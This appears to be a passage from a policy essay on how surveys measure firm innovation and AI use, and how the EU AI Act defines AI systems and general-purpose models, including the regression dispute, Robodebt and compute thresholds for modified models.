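Without the R&D section, the share of innovators rose from 19% to 30%. Nearly every firm in both samples replied, so differences in who answered can hardly explain the rise. In the same nine industries, the rate nearly doubled, from 22% in the combined survey to 41% in the voluntary one. Wilhelmsen writes that it more than doubled, but he seems to be comparing 19% with 41%. The 19% includes construction firms, which reported very little innovation and were not in the voluntary sample.

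The effect of removing the R&D section varied by industry. The share of innovators rose from 6% to 18% in construction, but only from 23% to 24% in architecture and engineering. One explanation is that builders who first see several pages about research conclude that the survey isn't meant for them and answer "no" from then on. Wilhelmsen also suggests that firms may pass a questionnaire full of financial questions to an accountant, who is less willing than a senior manager to make a best guess.

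Wilhelmsen had expected the additional innovators to be firms without R&D, but reported R&D also rose, and almost three times as many firms said they had bought R&D from others. The detailed R&D questions therefore seem to have discouraged positive answers of every kind, including those about R&D. He leaves open which set of figures is more accurate.

The higher rate in the voluntary survey probably has a different cause, since firms with no innovations to report are more likely to ignore a survey they don't have to answer. A modest difference between the firms that replied and those that didn't would be enough to explain it. If the true share of innovators was 32%, and 41% of the firms that replied were innovators, then about 26% of the others were.

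Statistics Norway followed up with a full-scale separate survey. Its report *Innovation in the business enterprise sector 2011-2013* (2015) shows a rate of product or process innovation activity more than 15 percentage points higher than in earlier combined surveys. Some of that could be real growth, because the years differ, but the earlier test suggests that the questionnaire more likely caused most of it. Norway ran the two surveys separately from the 2014 round onwards, and in 2018 the OECD advised against combining them.

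A survey's length and wording also affect how many firms report innovations. In 2015 Hoskens and Debackere ran an experiment with 2,148 small firms in less technology-intensive industries in Flanders, Belgium. They randomly assigned each firm either the official form, with 41 questions on 20 pages, or a short form, with nine questions on four pages. On the official form, firms that reported an innovation had to answer many more questions about it.

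| Type of innovation | Long form | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 16% | 33% |
| Process | 22% | 35% |
| Organisational | 25% | 42% |
| Marketing | 22% | 33% |

More firms returned the short form (72% against 54%), but this can't explain the gap. Product innovators who replied made up about 9% of all firms sent the long form (16% of 54%) and about 24% of those sent the short one (33% of 72%). If the short form had only attracted more replies, about 15 of every 18 additional respondents would have been product innovators, which is implausible for small firms of this kind.

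Hoskens and Debackere attribute the whole difference to the form's length, but the short form also had simpler questions and used the word "innovation" only once, in an explanatory box. They note that many small firms don't know the word. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fewer pages from that of plainer language.

The Dutch innovation rate jumped from 35% to 48% when the national statistics office replaced its paper form with a web survey. The web version showed one question at a time, so respondents couldn't see how much work a "yes" would bring. The Dutch statisticians considered the new format the main cause, although this was not an experiment and the two surveys covered different years.

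A short questionnaire may pick up real innovations that a long one discourages firms from reporting, along with trivial changes that a careful interviewer would reject. Kleinknecht's survey of Dutch R&D seemed to favor simpler questionnaires because they find innovations that others miss. Cirera and Muzi (2016), in *Measuring firm-level innovation using short questionnaires*, reached the opposite conclusion in an experiment in developing countries, where a few innovation questions inside a general business survey overestimated the innovation rate. When interviewers returned to some of the same firms with a longer questionnaire and asked for more detail, they found less innovation.

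### How many firms use AI

The same problems affect surveys of AI use. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, contrasts a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both use AI, but the US Census Bureau's old question was aimed at the first kind of business. The share of firms answering yes was 4.6% at the start of 2024 and more than doubled by September 2025.

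Firms' answers to the narrow question were reasonably consistent over time. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms expected in early 2025 to be using AI six months later, and the share that did so at mid-year roughly matched. But it was a mistake to treat these answers as a measure of all business use. The St. Louis Fed notes that several early papers took the low rates as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, while surveys of workers found 35% to 40% using it in their jobs.

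Eurostat asks a wider question. It lists eight technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition and image recognition, and asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use any of them for any business purpose. Among EU firms that use AI, 35% use it for marketing or sales and about 21% for production. On average across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it for production.

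The St. Louis Fed's economists used this European relationship to estimate how many American firms would report using AI if the survey question were wider. About 7% of American firms used AI for production in early 2025, from which the economists estimated that 34% used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau asked a wider question, only 17% reported using AI, half the estimate. Starting from the 10% measured in October, the same method would have predicted about 45%.

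The restriction to production therefore can't explain the whole gap between the American and European figures. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees also makes little difference. The St. Louis Fed's economists suspect that the list of technologies contributes to the gap, since a manager who doesn't think of dictation software as AI may still tick "speech recognition". Additional Census questions with longer lists found higher rates.

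American firms may also have read the old question more loosely than the economists assumed. A consultancy that drafts its reports with a chatbot could reasonably say that it uses AI to produce a service. So could one that uses AI only to find clients, if its manager doesn't clearly distinguish finding clients from producing the service. The old figure would then have already included some of the wider use, and multiplying it by five would have counted that use twice.

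Even when the question stays the same, the rate depends on how statisticians weight the answers. Bonney and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure was 32% when they weighted each firm by its number of employees, because large firms are more likely to use AI. The weighted figure is the share of the workforce employed by firms that use AI, and it doesn't measure how many workers use AI themselves.

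Both figures count firms rather than AI systems, so a shop with one chatbot subscription and a bank with hundreds of models each count as one user in the unweighted total. The surveys also largely let respondents decide what AI is, with a few examples or a list as a guide, whereas a law on AI systems has to define the term for everyone it covers.

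## What counts as an AI system

The AI Act takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, which also publishes the Frascati Manual. In 2019 the OECD's member countries adopted a set of principles on AI and had to agree which systems they covered. According to the OECD's *What is AI?*, they decided to define an "AI system" rather than "AI" because a system is more tangible. They defined it as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. Under this definition a thermostat is an AI system, because its owner sets the objective and its decision to switch on the boiler affects a real environment. This did little harm because the principles are not binding.

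In its 2021 proposal for a binding law, the European Commission counted software as an AI system only if its developers had used a technique listed in an annex. The list included machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists. It also included "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods", which would have covered much of the ordinary statistics in a bank or a government department. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might still leave loopholes for companies seeking to evade the law. The Commission planned to update the list itself, without going back to Parliament for a new law each time.

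In November 2023 the OECD's members revised their definition. They no longer required people to have defined the system's objectives, since a language model picks up objectives from its training data and its engineers may not know what these are. They also added "content" to the outputs and replaced "makes" with "infers", so that an AI system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's legislators adopted nearly the same wording and dropped the annex. They required a system to have some autonomy, whereas the OECD only notes that systems vary in autonomy. The 2026 amendments left the definition unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows.

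### What "infers" does in the definition

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the definition's seven elements one at a time. The table applies these elements to a payroll program that calculates wages from hours, pay rates and tax tables.

| Element | What satisfies it | Does the payroll program? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any computation, even on a quantum or biological computer | Yes |
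| Some autonomy | Producing an output that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Probably |
| Possible adaptiveness | Nothing, because learning during use is optional | Not needed |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Any goal, stated or deducible from the system's behaviour | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | An AI technique in the building of the system | No |
| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Any of these four | Yes, it decides what to pay |
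| Influence on physical or virtual environments | An effect on objects, data or other software | Yes, it moves money |

Without the word "infers", the definition would cover almost any useful program.

Inference has a wider meaning in the EU's AI Act than in engineering, where it means only running a trained model. *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, says it includes both obtaining outputs, which a payroll program also does, and the ability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which a payroll program lacks. The European Commission therefore reads "infers how" in the Act's definition as referring to the way developers build a system. A spam filter that never changes after release is still an AI system, because its developers derived it from e-mails that people had labelled as spam or not spam.

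The recital names two families of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". These statements are hard to reconcile, as the law-firm blog Data Protection Report points out, because people also write the rules of expert systems, a knowledge-based approach.

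An expert system could be said to "infer" because it combines its rules in ways that nobody wrote down. A doctor might supply one rule linking symptoms to an infection and another for choosing a drug based on the infection and the patient's allergies. The program then finds the path from the symptoms to the drug by itself, whereas a payroll program follows steps in an order that a programmer fixed. But a programmer with enough patience could write out every path in the expert system as fixed steps, and the resulting program would give identical advice without "inferring" in this sense.

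The legislators clearly meant to include some systems that don't learn from data. The amendments from the Council of the EU (2026) keep a separate rule on test data for high-risk AI systems built without "the training of AI models". That rule wouldn't apply to any system if only machine learning counted as AI.

### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published its guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission declined to provide a complete list of the systems the definition includes or excludes, and it warned against applying the definition mechanically.

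The definition covers all the main kinds of machine learning. Supervised learning, as in the spam filter, uses examples labelled with the right answers. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, for instance by grouping chemical compounds that might make similar drugs. Language models mostly use self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data itself, such as the next word of a sentence. A robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error uses reinforcement learning. The Commission also includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which belong to the logic- and knowledge-based family.

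It then describes four kinds of system that are, or may be, out.

| Kind of system | Example | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up the simulation of clouds in a weather forecast | They do not go beyond "basic data processing"; long-established use is a sign of this |
| Basic data processing | A database search, an ordinary spreadsheet, a sales dashboard | They follow fixed human instructions or only describe data |
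| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by preset rules | They apply predefined rules and do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average | A basic statistical rule can match their performance |

The Commission's reasons for excluding systems don't form a single test. They concern the age of the method for optimisation, the origin of the rules for heuristics and the quality of the results for prediction. A developer might train a large neural network to forecast a shop's bread sales and find that it does no better than the average of past sales. Read literally, the Commission's wording would exclude this network but include a more accurate one of the same design. Schuett found the same fault in definitions based on achieving goals, which exclude a self-driving car if it drives badly.

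The chess example also fits poorly with the EU's aim of aligning its definition with international work. In explaining the shared wording, the OECD discusses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as a symbolic AI system, whose good moves came largely from its "prodigious ability to reason about future trajectories in the game". Like the program in the chess example, Deep Blue searched ahead and scored positions. The EU and the OECD therefore seem to disagree about whether Deep Blue is an AI system, even though their definitions use almost the same words.

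### The dispute over regression

A disagreement with much more money at stake concerns regression, a family of statistical methods that estimate an outcome from several known facts. Linear regression estimates a quantity, such as the price of a house, by adding up weighted facts about it. Logistic regression estimates a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. It first adds up the weighted facts

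*z* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

and then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here the *x*'s are facts about the borrower, such as income and missed payments. A computer finds the constant *a* and the weights *b* that best fit the records of past borrowers. This matches the Commission's description of supervised learning.

In paragraph 42 of the guidelines, the European Commission excludes from the definition "systems used to improve mathematical optimisation or to accelerate and approximate" established methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It accepts that "those models" can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing. The exclusion could cover regression itself, or only software that makes regression run faster. The sentence is harder to interpret because regression is a statistical model, not an optimisation method. A computer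 uses an optimisation method to fit the model to the data.

Many readers took the Commission's guidelines as excluding regression itself. The journalist Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector, especially banks, had asked. Data Protection Report wrote more cautiously that such methods "could fall out of scope". It predicted a large effect if they did, because lenders use regression to score borrowers and insurers use it to price life and health cover. Many of those systems would otherwise face the Act's high-risk requirements, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for violations. It also said that a system probably could not avoid the Act by using regression as one part of something more complex.

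The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, drew the opposite conclusion from the same paragraphs. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) notes that the heading concerns improving mathematical optimisation, and concludes that regression is excluded only in that context. It also cites paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently from adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression used to decide who is eligible for public benefits would belong to the second group, so the Act would cover it. ICCL adds that how long people have used a method should not affect whether it counts as AI.

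ICCL has the better case on the Act itself. The recital includes approaches that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives" and makes no exception for old ones. Under its wording, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and regression enables at least modelling. The Commission's examples under the heading, weather simulation and satellite bandwidth, are engineering problems that involve no decisions about people.

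ICCL's argument is weaker as a reading of the guidelines, though. Paragraph 45 is about systems that adjust themselves, and a bank's scorecard normally keeps the same weights until somebody refits it. The remark about long use also makes little sense unless the Commission meant the established methods themselves. The banks therefore have some support in the guidelines but much less in the law, and this is risky because only the law binds a court.

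The Commission had several months after publication to clear this up, but the text it formally adopted in July kept the sentences that ICCL and Data Protection Report had quoted in February. The dispute has had limited effect so far because the high-risk duties for credit scoring and benefits don't start until December 2027. The Act's prohibitions already apply, with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Data Protection Report advises companies not to rely on the definition to avoid the prohibitions, since a prohibited practice will probably break some other law anyway.

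### One benefits tool built three ways

A hypothetical city pays a hardship allowance and wants software to decide who gets it. In the simplest version, officials write a points table. An applicant gets three points for having no income, two for each child and two for being behind with the rent. The city pays anyone with at least six points. A woman with no income and one child gets five points, so the city refuses her. If she is also behind with the rent, she gets seven and receives the allowance.

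In the next version, a developer fits a logistic regression to 5,000 past decisions by the city's caseworkers. The computer finds these weights:

*z* = −3 + 1.5 × (no income) + 1 × (number of children) + 1 × (rent arrears)

The city pays if the estimated probability that a caseworker would have approved the application is at least 50%, which happens when *z* is zero or more. The woman with no income and one child has a *z* of −0.5 and a probability of 38%. If she also has rent arrears, her *z* is 0.5 and her probability is 62%. Doubling every number in the formula gives the officials' table, so the two tools make the same decision about every possible applicant and differ only in where their numbers came from.

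In the last version, the developer uses 60 facts about each applicant from the same records to train a model made of several hundred decision trees, and no official could work out its decisions by hand.

| Version | Commission's 2021 proposal | AI Act, if regression is out | AI Act, on ICCL's reading | A law on automated benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points table | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
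| Logistic regression | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Decision trees | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Deciding on public benefits is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the city has a long list of duties if the tool counts as an AI system and none if it doesn't.

There may be good reasons to treat the three versions differently. According to the Council of the EU, the high-risk requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The decision trees could have all of these problems. The regression is transparent, since anyone can read its four numbers, but as exposed to bias as the trees. If caseworkers used to turn down large families unfairly, both models will learn to do so. The officials' table can be just as unfair, but someone would have had to choose the unfair rule and write it down.

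Leaving out regression is therefore fairly easy to justify if the concern is opacity, but hard to justify if the concern is discrimination. The OECD makes a related point about its own definition, noting that a simple system may still carry risk, although its makers may find it easier to show that it is safe. It adds that decisions about public benefits may raise more concern than other uses.

### Robodebt

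The Australian government seriously harmed benefit claimants with a calculation even simpler than the points table. Australians on unemployment and student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared these reports with the tax office's records of annual earnings. Previously, staff had investigated any discrepancies. Under Robodebt, if a person didn't explain a discrepancy, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result.

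Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job. He claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he earned nothing in them. The tax office has A$26,000 on record for the year, which the software divides by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight, so he seems to have concealed A$1,000 in each fortnight he claimed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule), the software will calculate an overpayment of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, even though he owes nothing.

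In 2019 the government conceded in court that an averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in June 2021, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

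If a European government ran the same software, the AI Act's rules on AI systems would almost certainly not apply to it. Officials wrote the rule that the software applied, and the software did nothing more advanced than take an average, which the Commission gives as an example of a method too simple to count as an AI system.

AI is a proxy for danger, and a rule based on it would have missed the danger of Robodebt completely. The scheme was harmful because it applied a false assumption about earnings to hundreds of thousands of people, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. This doesn't mean that the AI Act ought to cover averages. The scheme was already illegal under Australian social security law, and it lasted for years because officials didn't stop it, not because Australia had no law on AI.

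### Should a law use the term AI at all?

Schuett argued that the law shouldn't use the term "AI", at least not to set its scope. He was writing about earlier definitions and the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act.

1. Policymakers should use the term AI to set a law's scope only if they can define it in a way that suits regulation.
2. A suitable definition is neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. It is also precise, understandable to non-experts, practicable (so that people can apply it with little effort) and flexible.
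3. Existing definitions fail the most important of these requirements, because they cover far too much and are vague.
4. Better drafting won't solve the problem, because the term will always take in many systems with very different risks.
5. Policymakers should therefore not use the term to set a law's scope.

Schuett proposes that legislators start from the risk they want to reduce and describe what causes it. The cause could be a technique (such as reinforcement learning), an application (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as making decisions without human involvement). He prefers to combine these, giving the example of a law on facial recognition systems that use supervised learning and are meant for law enforcement.

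The final AI Act supports Schuett's argument about precision more strongly than the evidence he had when he wrote. Legislators replaced the list of techniques with the word "infers", the Commission took 12 pages to explain the definition, and lawyers and campaigners still disagree about whether it covers one of the most common methods in statistics. Schuett anticipated the objection that courts routinely interpret vague words. He replied that some words are vaguer than others, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. He was less opposed to the idea that courts might solve it better, which he attributed to differences between legal traditions.

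The claim that AI definitions cover too much is easier to answer. Over-inclusion is a problem if it places duties on people who shouldn't have them, and most duties in the AI Act depend on what a system is for. For most AI systems, the only duty is to support AI literacy among staff, which is light, so counting a chess program as AI places little burden on its maker. Schuett partly accepted this point. He called the term an "empty shell" in the 2021 proposal because the annexes of techniques and high-risk uses in practice determined what the rules covered, and he thought this was close to his own approach.

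However, if a broad definition is harmless for this reason, the Commission had little to gain by narrowing it. A shop that forecasts its sales with a regression has practically no duties under the Act whether or not regression counts as AI. The exclusion matters mainly to organisations that use regression for purposes on the high-risk list, such as lending, insurance or benefits, which are the uses that most worried legislators. The definition therefore has some effect, because a system must both meet it and have a listed use to be high-risk. Every exclusion removes some systems from the high-risk category, but adding harmless systems to the definition does not make that category any larger.

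Schuett's alternative has a similar weakness, because each condition in a combined definition can exclude harmful cases as well as harmless ones. His sample law would leave out a police facial recognition system that learned from unlabelled photographs, and a law on "benefit decisions based on supervised learning" would leave out both the points table and Robodebt. He also thought that a recruiting system based on "a simple statistical approach" would be less risky than one based on supervised learning, but logistic regression is both. For decisions about people, it seems better to define the scope by application and capability, not technique. The EU's data protection law already does something like this. Its provision on automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects doesn't require the software to be AI.

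Another defence of the term is that countries benefit from defining it the same way. The drafters of the AI Act wanted its definition to be close to the work of international organisations to "facilitate international convergence and wide acceptance". If several countries share a definition, a company can check its products once instead of once per country, and regulators can compare what they find. Schuett's approach would give up some of this benefit, since each law would have its own list of applications and capabilities. But the OECD doesn't mean its definition to prejudge what each country regulates, and it expects lawmakers to add criteria when they apply the definition in a specific context. Countries can also read the same words differently. A company that sells credit-scoring software in several countries that use the OECD wording would still have to find out, in each of them, whether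 a regression "infers".

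## What counts as a general-purpose AI model

The AI Act's rules for systems depend on what a system is for, but the large models behind chatbots have no single purpose. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a school each build a product on the same language model. The rules can assign each product a level of risk based on its use. But if the model tends to underrate women's qualifications, the fault may turn up in all three products, and only the company that trained the model is in a good position to find out why. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission similarly justifies regulating models on the grounds that companies that build on a model have to understand it before they can meet their own obligations.

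The EU's legislators therefore added a category for models. The law firm CMS notes that the final EU AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models" and doesn't mention the common term "foundation models". The Act's *Recital 97* calls for a definition that clearly separates models from systems, for legal certainty. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most also have to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, although providers of many open-source models are exempt.

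### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The definition is a single long sentence in Article 3(63) of the Act.

| Phrase | Effect |
|---|---|
| "an AI model" | Leaves a gap, because the Act doesn't define "model" |
| "including where" developers train it on a lot of data "using self-supervision at scale" | Describes the usual case without making it a condition |
| "displays significant generality" | Excludes specialised models, without saying how much generality is significant |
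| "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Requires breadth and a certain quality, without a number for either |
| "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market" | Treats a free download and a paid online service alike |
| "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications" | Requires that others could build different products on it |
| "except" models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Removes some models that meet all the other conditions |

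In Kaplow's terms this is a standard, since nobody can tell from the words alone how many tasks make a "wide range". The EU AI Act's recitals are a little more specific. Recital 98 states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example.

### The Commission's 10^23 test

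The Commission decided it couldn't list every task a general-purpose model should perform, and many small companies needed something simple to check. In July 2025 it therefore chose an "indicative criterion" with two parts. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code), or images or video from text.

The Commission derived the threshold of 10^23 FLOP from Recital 98. Compute reflects both parameters and data, so one threshold can replace two, and 10^23 FLOP is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a lot of data. However, the two tests can give different results. One of the Commission's eight unnamed reference models has 3.8 billion parameters, almost four times the number in Recital 98, but took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters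 but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold, because its developers trained it on far more data.

The threshold is low enough for a small company to cross. Going by the Commission's figures for another of the eight models, 10^23 FLOP takes about 57,000 hours on a high-end Nvidia chip, which would cost about $114,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The research group Epoch AI counts at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* records that the consultation draft had an even lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its original reference models, which academic and non-profit groups had built purely for research, were unrepresentative.

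The test only creates an expectation, which the wording of Article 3(63) can override. The Commission illustrates this with examples.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicative test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with a narrow range of abilities | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription only | 10^24 | Yes | No |
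| Music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | No |
| Sharpening low-resolution images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games only | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather or other physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

The image sharpener shouldn't meet the test, since it turns images into better images and the test requires images to be generated from text. The mistake doesn't change the result, because the model is too narrow to be general-purpose anyway. More importantly, every exception in these examples removes a model from the category. The Commission accepts that a model that fails the test can "exceptionally" still be general-purpose, but gives no example.

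The Commission promised to review the guidelines when technology or experience made it necessary, and its download page still offered the July 2025 version in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two 2026 dates for the guidelines but describes the same 10^23 test, so the dates are probably errors and not evidence of a revision.

### Measuring generality directly

The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and says it may use benchmarks in future. Its Joint Research Centre, which gives it scientific advice, had asked outside experts how this could work. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) started from 14 mental abilities and kept the four they considered most relevant: attention and search, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

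The method uses more than 16,000 existing test questions. A language model follows written instructions to rate how much of each ability every question demands. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The evaluator then averages the scores, or counts how many exceed a minimum, and compares the result with a cut-off. Before any testing, the method excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks.

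Burden and colleagues report scores for 15 language models but leave the choice of cut-off to policymakers. By the simple average, eight of the models would count as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3, four at 4, and only OpenAI's o1 at 4.5. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, scores 2.30 and would miss all three cut-offs, although people used it for a very wide range of tasks. At a cut-off of 4, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, would not qualify because it scores 3.73, but a distilled model with 14 billion parameters would, with a score of 4.13.

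These results suggest that the method measures how capable a model is more than how general it is. Burden and colleagues propose calibrating the scale so that about one person in 10,000 could answer a question at level 4, but the legislators are unlikely to have meant this by "competently". The Commission's compute test is cruder but seems closer to the wording of the Act, at least for language models.

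### When a modified model gets a new provider

Companies rarely train a large model from scratch if they can adapt an existing one. The law then has to determine whether the adapted model counts as new and who is responsible for it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), frequent updates make new models increasingly hard to tell from modified versions of existing ones.

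The Commission avoids the problem for the original provider by treating everything that provider does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's duties continue. If a different company modifies the model, the Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as an indicator, and treats the other company as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

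Suppose a lab trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company modifies it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, making it much better at planning cyberattacks. The company doesn't become a provider under the one-third test, because it used only one sixth of the original compute, and one third would be 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the result for the same 5 × 10^24 FLOP in other circumstances.

| Situation | Threshold (FLOP) | Is the company spending 5 × 10^24 FLOP a provider? |
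|---|---|---|
| It modifies the lab's model and knows the original compute | 10^25 | No |
| It modifies the lab's model and can neither learn nor estimate the original compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes, with the extra duties for systemic risk |
| It modifies the lab's model under the consultation draft | About 3 × 10^21 | Yes |
| It trains a new language model of its own | 10^23 | Yes |

In the second row, the Commission replaces the unknown figure with 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold for the most capable models. A company that can't estimate the original compute therefore faces a stricter threshold than one that can. With a credible estimate of at least 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the company in this case would not have a provider's duties.

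The last row is harder to justify. A new model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be at 50 times the general-purpose threshold, but a company that uses the same amount of compute to improve a much stronger model may have no obligations as a model provider.

The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would treat small and large models equally. With the approximation for training compute given earlier, a modification that trains all *N* parameters on *d* tokens exceeds a third of the original compute if

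6 × *N* × *d* > ⅓ × 6 × *N* × *D*

where *D* is the number of tokens in the original training. *N* cancels out, leaving *d* > *D*/3. For ordinary training, then, the rule asks whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer.

The amount of data used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the modification is dangerous. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. Researchers have transferred advanced abilities between models with about 1,000 examples. If each example contained 2,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be 2 million tokens, and the threshold would be 2.5 million times larger.

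The rule has a reasonable defence. A low threshold would burden the thousands of companies that fine-tune models for harmless purposes such as answering customers' questions. The original provider of a model with systemic risk must also keep assessing it throughout its life. The Commission argues that such a provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of modifications above the threshold, which implies that the provider should consider smaller ones. But the provider can't do much about those once other companies have downloaded the model's parameters.

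It is also unclear how strictly the Commission will apply the one-third threshold. The guidelines make it an indicator of significant change, so the Commission could still argue that a company becomes a provider by making a small but dangerous modification. But in its *General FAQ*, the Commission tells companies that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the threshold. A company that relied on that answer would have good reason to complain if the Commission later took a different view, though neither document binds a court.

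### Judging a modification by behaviour

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposed comparing how a model behaves before and after a modification, and described two ways to do this. They wrote this study for the Joint Research Centre too.

The measure Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer uses the ability scores described above. An evaluator takes the difference between the old and new score for each of the four abilities, ignores the sign, and adds up the differences. If a modification raises all four scores by 0.3, the distance is 1.2. If a modification teaches the model to design nerve agents but leaves the four scores unchanged, the distance is zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses improvements on a few specific tasks, but they prefer it because the Act defines general-purpose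 models by their breadth.

The other measure compares the two models' answers question by question. It corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means the models always choose the same answer, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would. Suppose an evaluator gives both versions of a model two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. All the figures are invented.

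| Questions | Original correct | Modified correct | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 85% | 85% | 73% | 95% | 0.81 |
| Chemical weapons | 25% | 85% | 25% | 28% | 0.04 |

The two versions are nearly identical on general knowledge but about as different as unrelated models on chemical weapons. This measure would therefore detect the dangerous modification, but only if the test includes questions about chemical weapons. It would also flag a modification that made the model worse at those questions, so the evaluator has to check accuracy as well.

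Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the threshold for each measure as a policy choice and do not set one. They also considered using compute or data as a substitute for testing behaviour that would take fewer resources. They concluded that researchers would first have to measure how well such quantities predict changes in behaviour, and they propose experiments to do this. The Commission bases its one-third threshold on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will make a significant difference, and it cites no such experiments.

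Testing every fine-tuned model would be expensive, so regulators have good reason to keep a compute threshold for general changes. They could add a short set of targeted tests for dangerous abilities and apply them to modifications of any size. The broad measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer suits the Act's definition of generality, but it shares the main weakness of the one-third rule.

### Models trained on DNA

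Some of the largest non-language models are trained on genetic sequences. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, released Evo 2 in 2025. It has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual approximation for training compute gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 22 times the Commission's threshold.

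| Test | Does Evo 2 meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | Yes |
| Generates language, or images or video from text | No, it generates DNA sequences |
| Recital 98: a billion parameters, a lot of data, self-supervision | Yes |
| Article 3(63): significant generality and a wide range of distinct tasks | Debatable |
| Article 3(63): others can build different products on it | Yes |
| Burden and colleagues: takes instructions for flexible tasks | Probably not |

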